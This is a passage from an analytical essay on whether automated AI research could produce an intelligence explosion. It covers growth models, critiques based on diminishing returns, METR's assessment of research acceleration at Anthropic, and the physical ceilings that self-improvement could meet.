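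The efficiency condition is still r above 1. The capability condition is λμ/((1 − σ)β) above 1. Here μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks when technology improves by 1 per cent, and σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, describes how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 again, each doubling of technology must remove at least 29 per cent of the remaining human-only share if no task can make up for any other (σ = 0). If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, 13 per cent is enough. In this model people always keep some share of the work, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough.

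The standard model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful pieces, have people or machines do them in parallel, and combine the results. A thousand researchers may manage that, but it doesn't follow that a billion could. The essay still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

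A worked example shows why that could be so. Suppose the case with r = 2 runs as before until efficiency has risen 100-fold, which takes 2.1 years, and additional AI researchers contribute nothing from then on. Growth immediately begins to slow, but the existing workforce is by then so productive that efficiency still rises another 23-fold in the following year. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but most of what would worry or excite people about the process remains.

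Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. It holds hardware fixed, although better AI could speed up chip research and earn money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these feedback loops and finds that growth becomes explosive if together they are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

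Such results are sensitive to the inputs. An earlier version of the paper put the threshold at automating about 13 per cent of tasks in each sector. In a conference presentation, *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, Luk (2025) pointed out that this low figure came mainly from a high returns ratio for hardware research. With a ratio of 2 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. He also asked how stable the ratios would be in the future. The models take these ratios as given, so they don't predict whether the ratios will change.

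### Acceleration without infinity

In the standard model, growth that keeps accelerating is always singular, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite date. In August 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* showed that this result depends on the model's formula and doesn't hold for all accelerating growth. The time a quantity takes to become infinite is the sum of the times it takes to make each successive gain. If a quantity A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year, its first doubling takes six months, the second takes three, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to one year, so the growth is singular.

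Now suppose the rate is A × log A, using the natural logarithm. A then squares about every eight months, so starting from 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This growth is super-exponential, since the percentage growth rate rises forever, but it has no singularity. Each squaring takes the same amount of time, so A is finite on every date.

Ord suggests that growth could accelerate without becoming infinite if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way, and even a little duplicated effort would push growth outside that range. This case would be of minor interest if it were the only way to get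 acceleration without infinity.

### Ord's theorem

A more important correction is that real AI systems improve in steps. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain in efficiency helping research immediately. But a half-trained model can't do research, so each improvement has to wait for a training cycle to finish before it can contribute to the next.

If every cycle takes the same time, even very fast growth stays finite at any given time. Suppose A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A² to it. After successive cycles, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity by the end of the first cycle, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. But if a cycle takes six months, the stepwise version still passes three million in two and a half years.

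Singular growth therefore needs cycles that keep getting shorter, and the theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the exact condition. Growth in steps is singular if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times of all the cycles add up to a finite total.
- The improvements from all the cycles add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. If the improvements add up to a finite total, the level can never rise by more than that total, however many cycles there are.

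These two conditions are also sufficient. If the generation times add up to, say, four years, then every cycle finishes within four years. If the improvements also add up to infinity, the process needs only a finite number of cycles to pass any given level, so it passes every level before the four years are up.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, but the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up to infinity, so growth is not singular. In another, the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01. The total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, so growth is singular.

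Suppose the first cycle takes a year in both examples and A starts at 1. In the non-singular example, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits. In the singular example, A is about 11 after ten years and about 70 after fifty, and it becomes infinite shortly after the hundredth year. The non-singular example is far more worrying as a model of an intelligence explosion, even though A never becomes infinite. Singular growth is therefore neither necessary for an explosion nor enough to guarantee one.

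### A floor under the generation time

Solomonoff's 1985 model is a more realistic example of a shrinking generation time. Computer speed had been doubling every couple of years, following Moore's law. He supposed that AI programs running on those computers would take over the work of sustaining this trend. Each doubling of speed would then make the AI programs work twice as fast and halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, as in Chalmers's example of shortening cycles, so speed in the model becomes infinite at year 4.

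The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed grows more slowly than exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite and growth is not singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts the boundary slightly above n × log n, which is very close to the second case.

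Both models assume that every generation takes the same research effort, measured in machine time. But sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and money, and factories need time to produce each new generation of chips. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and all later ones take 3 months. Speed has risen 16-fold after 3.75 years and 256-fold after 4.75. It never becomes infinite, but it keeps rising 16-fold every year until something else stops it.

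Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how long each loop takes. The quickest loops, which change only the software around a model, would soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed, and the slower ones include steps that take a minimum amount of time. Outside review of results could be one such step.

If each cycle goes on improving the technology by a constant percentage, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expects four phases:

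1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls, and the percentage growth rate rises. This is the super-exponential phase.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again, at a much faster, machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, which could come from hardware, algorithms, data or intelligence itself, and growth levels off.

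Acceleration ends with phase 2, but most of the gain could come in phase 3. In the example with a three-month floor, the four doublings until the generation time reaches the floor take 3.75 years and multiply speed by 16. The next six take a year and a half and multiply it by 64. The explosion can therefore continue after acceleration ends. Whether it does depends on how fast the exponential growth is when the generation time reaches its floor, and how far away the ceiling is.

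An explosion might not require the curve of progress to change shape. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord regards this as potentially dangerous in itself. Whether it would count as an intelligence explosion depends on how much a few decades of such progress could achieve.

### What measurements can settle

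Measuring r, or the rate at which AI progress is speeding up, can't settle whether growth will be singular, because the theorem's conditions apply to the whole infinite series of cycles and any measurement covers only a few of them. In Solomonoff's model, the versions with and without a three-month floor are identical for the first 3.75 years. At four years, the version with the floor has reached 32, while the version without it has reached infinity.

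Rising growth rates are not enough either. Ord imagines an intelligence measure that grows by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months. On the standard model, this would suggest growth towards an infinity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite.

Even if the standard formula were correct, small errors in the exponents would matter. Suppose p is 1.05 in one world and 0.95 in another, again starting from 1 with a rate constant of 1 a year. After a year, A is 2.79 in the first world and 2.65 in the second, a difference of about 5 per cent. After 20 years, it is infinite in the first and about a million in the second. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure at the start which world we are in.

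The exponents may also change over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI accelerates some parts of its own development but not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, because the other process still has to run. Early measurements would correctly show acceleration, but it would soon end.

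Thorstad objects that Chalmers draws a global conclusion from local evidence. The same objection applies to a sceptic who finds r below 1 today and concludes that an explosion is impossible. Ord treats measurements of r as real but limited evidence. He recommends also watching how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

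The explosion argument concerns finite growth, and measurements are more useful for predicting this than for predicting unbounded growth. Predicting whether efficiency will rise a hundredfold requires knowing the returns over only the next seven doublings, though that still means predicting how r will change over them.

### The same progress on different scales

All these results depend on what A stands for. Efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of AI work a chip can do, but there is no agreed unit for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of growth.

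Whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, as chess ratings show. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of their playing strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold each decade. Ord doubts that there is a fact about which description is better.

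Changing the scale can also turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, but taking a logarithm can't remove a true infinity, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. The returns ratio r is similarly robust. Tadepalli notes that the level of technology "has no natural units", so data can determine only ratios such as r. Measuring technology by the square of efficiency, for example, would halve both β and the exponent that links technology to AI labour, leaving r unchanged.

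When one measure of a system's performance has an upper limit and another doesn't, the second can become infinite without any infinite change in the system itself. Suppose a system fails on one task in 100, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between failures rises tenfold each time, and becomes infinite if the system stops failing altogether. Its success rate, meanwhile, rises only from 99 per cent to 100.

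The time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR, has a similar problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kind of tasks METR sets. The system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience. Likewise, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and notes that the narrow ones could accelerate alone.

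### Does capability lag behind hardware?

Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion draws on a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of computing power and performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, Thorstad argues, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require far more.

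The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He challenges anyone who believes that to explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why increasing it would proportionately increase the ability to design better machines.

Ord's point about scales answers much of the objection for chess and Go. Elo ratings are logarithmic by construction, so a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in playing strength, and the "linear" result is partly due to the choice of scale.

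The reply is weaker for weather prediction. People who use forecasts want more days of warning, so days are a natural measure of progress. If each extra day requires several times as much computing power as the last, returns are diminishing on the measure that matters to users. Someone could choose another scale on which the progress looked exponential, but they would have to show that it measured something useful.

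Thorstad invites defenders to produce a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and says none had done so. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. According to Tadepalli, it has doubled every four to seven months. This counts against the claim that performance can grow only linearly, but the time horizon covers a limited range of tasks and can become infinite even if general intelligence does not.

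Ord's result about infinities doesn't refute the objection either, because the explosion argument concerns finite gains. In the earlier case, where efficiency becomes infinite after 2.5 years, if useful intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of efficiency, both become infinite on the same date. But after 2.4 years, when efficiency has risen 3,125-fold, intelligence is only 3.5 on this scale. It reaches 10 about two hours before the infinity, when the cycles would have to be impossibly short. Once the generation time reached any realistic minimum, intelligence would grow only linearly.

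Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how much efficiency gains improve the ability to do AI research specifically. The standard model avoids this problem by counting workers, since doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run, whatever it does to their intelligence. But this leaves open whether a larger workforce of the same quality could keep finding improvements as the easy ones ran out.

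## Do good ideas get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them?

In most fields that economists have measured, good ideas get harder to find, and AI research is probably no exception. This alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion. In the standard model, progress accelerates whenever the returns ratio r is above 1, even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2026, an outside group working inside a leading AI company measured how much progress had sped up and found a larger increase than some forecasters had expected. But people there were still handing work over to machines, which can speed up research for a while even when r is well below 1.

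### The case from diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The ones left are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. He thinks the productivity of nearly all research eventually falls in the same way, although it may hold steady or even rise at first.

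Research has become less productive in fields as different as medicine and agriculture. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth as before.

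The example closest to AI is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity kept doubling because the industry increased the labour and money it put into research by about 7 per cent a year. Thorstad calls this increase unsustainable and sees no sign that improving AI will be an exception.

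Another explanation for the decline is what the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) called the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They start later, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Each discovery would therefore take more work even if the remaining discoveries were no harder than the old ones.

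This second explanation applies less well to machines. Every human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, whereas a developer can train a model once and then copy it, and a single model can know many specialties. The first explanation still applies, because copying a model doesn't replace the easy ideas that have already been found. Thorstad accepts that machines may have better memories and other cognitive advantages, and says this is compatible with falling research productivity. He is right, but the explosion argument requires only that these advantages grow fast enough to outweigh the fall.

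### Chollet's model of linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that exponential growth in scientific effort is cancelled out by exponential growth in difficulty. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observes that the number of scientists has grown exponentially for centuries, while understanding seems to him to have grown roughly linearly. He doubts, for example, that anyone understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940.

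He tested the second half of this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and pick the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scores 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

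Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the three scores he gives don't fit one. In an exponential decline, each score is the same fraction of the one before, so at the ratio of the first two scores, the third researcher would get 120 instead of 246. In his numbers, the first researcher takes the exceptional ideas, and the decline after that is much gentler. Ideas still get harder to find, but the scores give little support to the rate of decline he needs.

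He then applies the exponential version to an AI that researches AI and builds each discovery into itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so their total value approaches a fixed limit. The AI's speed therefore levels off while the value of each new discovery keeps shrinking, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. He concludes that even linear progress would require exponentially increasing computing resources.

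This model is another series of shrinking gains. It has a ceiling because it assumes a finite pool of discoveries, but it does not determine how high that ceiling is. Chollet concedes that progress could be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries were available. An intelligence explosion could fit inside that early stretch. He also admits that new fields make new discoveries possible, which would invalidate the simple model. He replies that new fields get harder to find in the same way, but he offers no data for this and tells readers to take the model as "something you've read on a random blog".

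The claim that science has progressed linearly is also hard to test, because understanding has no natural unit. His essay does show that a great deal of extra effort can go into a field without visibly speeding it up.

### When the researchers are the product

The fishing analogy leaves out that more efficient AI software supplies more AI researchers, which makes AI research unusual. Fish don't help catch other fish, and a new drug doesn't discover drugs. Falling productivity shows that β is above 0, which users of the standard model already assume, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

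Moore's law is Thorstad's best example of declining research productivity, yet each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of hardware capacity. Over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, a doubling every two years comes to 21.5 doublings of capacity, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5, the value that Luk questioned when it appeared in an earlier model of explosive growth. If chips had been able to do the research, and each doubling of their capacity had doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated.

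But chips weren't doing the research, so the calculation shows only that r can be high even when productivity falls steeply. It doesn't show that r is high for AI software or that it would stay high. A sceptic can reasonably expect r to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

An r below 1 would not rule out a large burst of progress either, if the workforce grew suddenly. In September 2026 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist published a white paper on this possibility. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports the group's estimate that once AI systems are as good at research as human experts, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

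Suppose that this multiplies a company's research workforce by 1,000 when efficiency is growing at 100 per cent a year, in the unfavourable case where λ is 0.4, β is 0.8 and r is therefore 0.5. Because of duplicated effort, the pace of progress would initially rise only sixteenfold. Efficiency would still rise about 146-fold in the first year, compared with about twofold with the original staff. The growth rate would fall from the first day, but it would take two years and four months to return to 100 per cent a year, and by then efficiency would have risen 1,000-fold.

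In the model's terms, this process fizzles out. The example favors the defenders in one respect, because it assumes that a workforce a thousand times larger wastes effort at the same rate as a small one. The white paper is more cautious than the example. Olson reports that it treats an explosion as far from certain and lists diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and slow training runs among the things that could prevent one.

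### Estimates of r for AI software

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast efficiency and research effort have each grown. They usually measure efficiency by how much less computing power a newer program needs to match an older one's score. Effort is harder to measure, so they use substitutes such as the number of people publishing in the field.

Epoch AI applied this approach to several kinds of software in 2024. It estimated that r was somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from evidence of this kind that r could well be above 1 for AI software as a whole. In a later forecast, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

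The range is this wide partly because small changes in the measure of effort change r a lot. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort grows by 50 per cent a year, r is 1.7. If effort also doubles every year, r is 1, and if it grows by 150 per cent, r is about 0.76. Nobody knows how fast effort is growing inside AI companies this precisely. Headcounts leave out changes in the quality of the staff and, more importantly, growth in the computing power each researcher has for experiments. If that extra computing power produced some of the progress, an estimate of r that credits researchers with all the progress is too high. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all of the research.

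### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to check whether progress has sped up at a company that already uses AI heavily in its research. METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

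The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the evidence for this comes from models that had not been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump,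 at the model Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

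| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, benchmark index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, same index, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic, documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, informal polls about their own work | about 12 |

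Unlike the other rows, the last one measures employees' own estimates of their productivity. Those who used the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express notes was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR regards such answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their productivity.

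The polls and the benchmark index do not necessarily conflict, though. In the standard model, a workforce that does 12 times as much work doubles the pace if λ is about 0.28. A value that low would mean that much of the effort was duplicated or wasted. It could also mean that employees exaggerated, or that their work had to wait for something AI did not speed up, such as time on the company's chips.

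METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. But it thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Even with these qualifications, the result counts against a simple version of the argument from diminishing returns. If each improvement is harder than the last, a company has to increase its research effort just to keep its old pace, and increase it much more to go faster. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress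 over the following 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

Thorstad could accept all of this. He allows that research can advance a little beyond current knowledge without serious trouble, and one good year at one company is an advance of that size.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anyone trying to estimate r would need these numbers. Someone who doubts METR's conclusion can examine the benchmark trend but not the rest of the case.

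Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis. His reason is serious if the speed-up is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

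METR has potential conflicts of interest too. It admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it might have wanted investors to believe that its research was accelerating. But it also had safety commitments that depended on how much AI sped up its work, which gave it a reason to report a low number.

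The public figures did understate the speed-up. In August Anthropic published a risk report that described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

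Part of the disagreement arises because Anthropic was describing the effect of AI in the summer, whereas METR's headline figure is for October and includes every cause of acceleration. If the pace had doubled by October and AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, as METR's central figures suggest, then AI alone had multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.8. That is still not quite a doubling, although the uncertainty easily extends past 2.

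Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

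### Does a doubled pace mean that r is above 1?

A twofold speed-up is not enough to determine r, because moving work from people to machines can raise the pace once without making the process self-sustaining. In the earlier unfavourable case, where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.8, the pace roughly doubles if AI help makes the effective research workforce six times as large. After that, the workforce grows only as fast as efficiency, which is too slow to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. By the time efficiency has risen sixfold, its growth has returned to the original rate.

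With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, the same doubling of pace would need a workforce only about 2.4 times as large, and growth would keep accelerating afterwards. The benchmark trend could look much the same in both cases for the first few months. An observer could tell them apart only by knowing how much research the AI systems contributed, or by waiting to see whether the pace kept rising without people handing over more work.

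Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a program can check. Developers train their models on problems of this kind by rewarding outputs that lead to a correct answer. He accepts that the resulting abilities are real but argues that they do not show progress in the other skills a self-improving system would need. METR makes part of the same point when it limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and lists the index's focus on checkable problems as a reason the index may overstate the acceleration.

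Salvaggio's objection is stronger against broad claims about intelligence than against the self-improvement loop, because much of AI research is programming, and machines have become better at programming. The objection would succeed against the loop if the hardest part of research were deciding which problems are worth solving. Whether machines can do that well depends partly on knowledge that nobody has written down.

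### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic publishes another measure of the loop, its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

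Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index is also better evidence of how much work has been handed over to AI than of r, because AI's share of the work doesn't determine how much faster research gets. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. METR's larger figure is possible if AI also saves time on the work it shares with people. But a task that Claude leads might take longer than it would have taken an expert, in which case the index would rise without research getting any faster.

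The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the increase from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and that almost full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But AI probably took over the easiest work first, so the same pace is unlikely to continue to 100 per cent unless models improve enough to compensate.

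### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed sceptical case based on recent data, in a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. He expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion, because the self-improvement loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself".

One way to interpret this is that a loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If the present loop is five to ten times too weak, each improvement leads to one only a tenth to a fifth as large. The later improvements together would add 11 to 25 per cent to the first, and the process would die out unless people kept adding effort from outside.

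Naam's evidence is that AI models do worse on real research tasks than on benchmarks. OpenAI published data on how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded only 86 per cent of the time. Naam reports that over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time were about 15 minutes long, and that July was no better than the average. METR's benchmark had put the corresponding figure for Mythos Preview at three hours of coding work. Naam estimates from benchmark trends that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about four hours, which is 16 times longer than the research tasks suggest.

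He acknowledges that the tasks in the two sets differ. The flat trend is also hard to interpret because researchers who get a better model may give it harder or vaguer tasks, even if those tasks would take a person the same amount of time. The success rate could then stay level while the model became much more useful. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks stay the same, but they leave out the vague ones.

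Naam's estimate depends most on the assumption that AI contributes to the loop mainly when it works alone. METR's later findings count against this. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance and little from autonomous work, so a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make a research team much faster. On the crude interpretation above, if AI has added 80 per cent to Anthropic's pace, each improvement leads to another about 44 per cent as large. The loop would then be a little over two times too weak, instead of five to ten. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the present speed-up reflects everything that has made the models good, including more computing power, while the loop's strength depends on what the next improvement will add. But the result suggests that Naam's range may be too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic.

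Naam sorts self-improvement into five types and says the runaway type occurs only if someone finds accelerating returns. This is true by definition if he means that the whole loop must accelerate, but if he means that individual discoveries must become easier, it is wrong on the standard model, where r can be above 1 even though every discovery is harder than the last.

Smith, introducing the post, was agnostic about the argument and doubted that it matters much in practice. He wrote that AI is improving so quickly that it will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion. That is a fair point about the distant outcome, but a 14-year transition leaves far more time to correct mistakes than a one-year transition.

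Naam's case is strongest on full automation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR about "signs of life", but these were reasons to expect such contributions soon, not examples of them. As long as those parts still need people, a larger AI workforce will speed up the rest of the research and then have to wait for human researchers.

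## Which physical, computational and data limits would it meet?

Self-improvement could meet two kinds of limit, ceilings and bottlenecks. A ceiling is a level of capability that the process cannot pass, such as the level set by the fastest computer that physics allows. A bottleneck limits how fast capability rises, but not how far. If a factory needs two years to build each new generation of chips, capability can keep rising, but only at the factory's pace.

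Either a ceiling or a bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion. The ceilings set by physics are almost certainly too high to prevent one, but those set by present algorithms might be low enough. Nobody knows where the algorithmic ceilings are. The most serious bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments, and even some defenders of the idea accept that it could block an explosion driven by software alone.

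### Ceilings, from the farthest to the nearest

The most distant limit is on what intelligence itself can achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game, and would fail to predict some chaotic systems.

Hutter (2012) defines this ceiling mathematically in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its average performance across all of them, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real machines could come ever closer to it.

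Games show how near or far such a ceiling can be. Anyone can learn perfect play in noughts and crosses, and greater intelligence can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game is far beyond any practical computer, so players can keep improving. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of his scale, though he can't rule it out. He also notes that a tiny difference in score between two agents near the top might decide which of them prevails, so an upper limit on scores does not imply a limit on their consequences.

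Energy and matter are the next limits. The speed of light, quantum noise and gravity all restrict what a computer of a given size can do, but *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* concludes that these limits are very far away. The Sun alone gives off more than ten trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Expanding beyond the solar system would be slow, because the next star is years away even at the speed of light, but an explosion doesn't need another star. Hutter thinks that turning just the Earth into the most efficient computer possible would reasonably approximate a true singularity.

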